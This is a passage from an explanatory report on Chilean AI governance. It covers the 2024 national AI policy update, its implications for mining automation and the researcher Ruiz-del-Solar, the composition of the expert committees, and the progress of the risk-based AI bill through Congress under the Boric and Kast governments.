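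The 2024 update reflects this change. It keeps the target date of 2031 and concentrates on the third part of the policy. Before writing it, the ministry drew on a UNESCO assessment with more than 300 participants, and 640 people answered an online consultation. New objectives cover the environment, children, discrimination, cultural heritage and international cooperation. The Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025) made the update official on 28 January 2025.

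The ministry also changed its definition of AI. In 2021 it used an OECD definition that covered systems making predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. The newer OECD definition covers systems that infer, from the data they receive, how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It no longer requires humans to set the goals, and it adds "content" to the list of outputs, which brings in chatbots. The AMTC's controller for the rock-breaking arm clearly qualifies because it learned from data. It is less clear whether the loading system does, since it follows rules copied from operators.

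The update's most relevant additions for mining concern work. It calls for a national strategy to forecast changes in employment, help with planning retraining, and a review of labour law to protect workers' rights when technology changes. The policy makes retraining a task for the state, and the retraining is meant to favour formal jobs at lower risk of automation. Ruiz-del-Solar instead says that automation moves people to physically safer work around the same mine, but a driver who becomes a remote operator may now have a job that the next generation of machines will take.

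### The expert committees and CENIA

Ruiz-del-Solar is not listed on the Senate's 2019 technical committee, on the 12-member expert committee for the 2021 policy, among the reported guests at the ChatGPT meeting, or on the 11-member committee of 2024. Néstor Becerra, a fellow professor in his electrical engineering department at the Universidad de Chile, took part in all four, as did Juan Velásquez from industrial engineering in the same faculty.

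Eight of the 12 experts from 2021 were on the 2024 committee, along with three newcomers. Outsiders had few chances to join once the ministry had picked its first group, so Ruiz-del-Solar's absence is weak evidence of either the government's opinion of his work or his interest in taking part.

Ruiz-del-Solar's absence from the committees may have affected which subjects they covered. The 2021 and 2024 committees had 15 different members between them, including computer scientists, economists, lawyers and a sociologist. None appears to have been a specialist in robotics or mining, judging by the posts and degrees the ministry listed. People from industry took part in the wider consultations and could have raised both subjects there. Ruiz-del-Solar may have done so too, since the ministry didn't publish the names of the thousands who attended its events, and the Senate report thanks unnamed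 participants in some meetings.

CENIA came out of the 2021 policy, and its director, Álvaro Soto of the Universidad Católica, was on all three committees. The centre's 2022 report does not list Ruiz-del-Solar among the researchers in its five research lines, and there is no known evidence that he has joined since. Working at the Universidad de Chile or directing another state-funded centre would not make him a member.

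### The AI bill

The policies set goals but do not bind companies. Guerra (2026), in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a paper for the Library of Congress, found that even for the state's own use of AI, Chile had so far relied on guidance in the form of circulars, codes of ethics and recommendations. The AI bill would replace some of this guidance with enforceable duties.

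President Gabriel Boric's government sent the AI bill to Congress in May 2024, and Congress merged it with a bill from 2023. The combined text covers AI systems, robotics and related technologies. It follows the European Union's AI law in placing more duties on those who develop or use systems that can do more harm. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) gives the four risk levels as unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk.

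The bill bans some uses, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour. With narrow exceptions, it also bans identifying people remotely and in real time in public places by their faces or other bodily features. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order face strict limits and extra obligations. A new institution would supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean tax unit that rises with inflation.

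It is unclear how the bill would treat a driverless loader. Mining isn't among the four areas, and a loader doesn't make decisions about anyone's schooling, job or medical care. But it could kill someone, which is a good reason for a law based on possible harm to treat it as high-risk. However, mines already reduce that danger by keeping people away from such machines. If Ruiz-del-Solar's proposal for moving safety zones went ahead, people and machines would work closer together. The software that sets the boundaries would then be the main protection, which would strengthen the case for an outside audit.

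The bill would also impose duties on several parties at once: providers, importers, distributors and "implementers" (those who put a system to use), whether Chilean or foreign, if they are domiciled in Chile. If the AMTC licensed its controller to a foreign manufacturer and a Chilean mine then bought that manufacturer's loaders, the mine would presumably be the implementer. It is less clear whether the centre or the manufacturer would count as the provider, which would matter to a university centre with a small legal budget.

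Academics as well as politicians criticized the bill. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, two law professors and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) started from Europe's experience with its own law and examined what they saw as tensions and limitations in the bill's design.

The government of José Antonio Kast, who succeeded Boric, wants a different law. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's version "incongruent", and T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported on 30 August that the government would replace the entire text within days. The new version would draw on the approaches of the United States and Singapore and try to encourage investment. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, Corvalán (2026) reported that experts warned it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without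 leaving people's rights unprotected.

By early November, the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft of the replacement, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute was over 100% accelerated depreciation for technology companies, a tax break that lets them deduct the full cost of an investment immediately instead of over several years.

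Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays 25% tax on profits and spends 100 million pesos on servers that are normally depreciated over five years. Ordinary depreciation lets it deduct 20 million a year, which saves it 5 million in tax each year. Under the proposal, it would save 25 million in the first year and nothing in the next four. The total saving is the same, but the treasury would collect 20 million less in the first year and recover it over the next four.

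The Senate's science committee waited for the government's text, but it did not arrive. In early November, the committee voted unanimously to approve the idea of legislating, which sent the existing bill to the full Senate. The senators agreed only that there should be a law on the subject. Their vote is weak evidence that they agreed on the European model, because they knew a rival text was coming. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and CNN Chile reported that the ministry should submit its version by then.

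As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign of a vote on the main AI bill in the full Senate or of the government's amendment. The bill is already in its second chamber, so if the Senate rewrites it as the government wants, it will have to go back to the deputies. In July, the deputies approved in general, with 128 votes, a separate bill against deepfakes, which are faked images or recordings of real people. Cooperativa reported the vote in *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026), whose headline describes that bill, too, as one that regulates AI.
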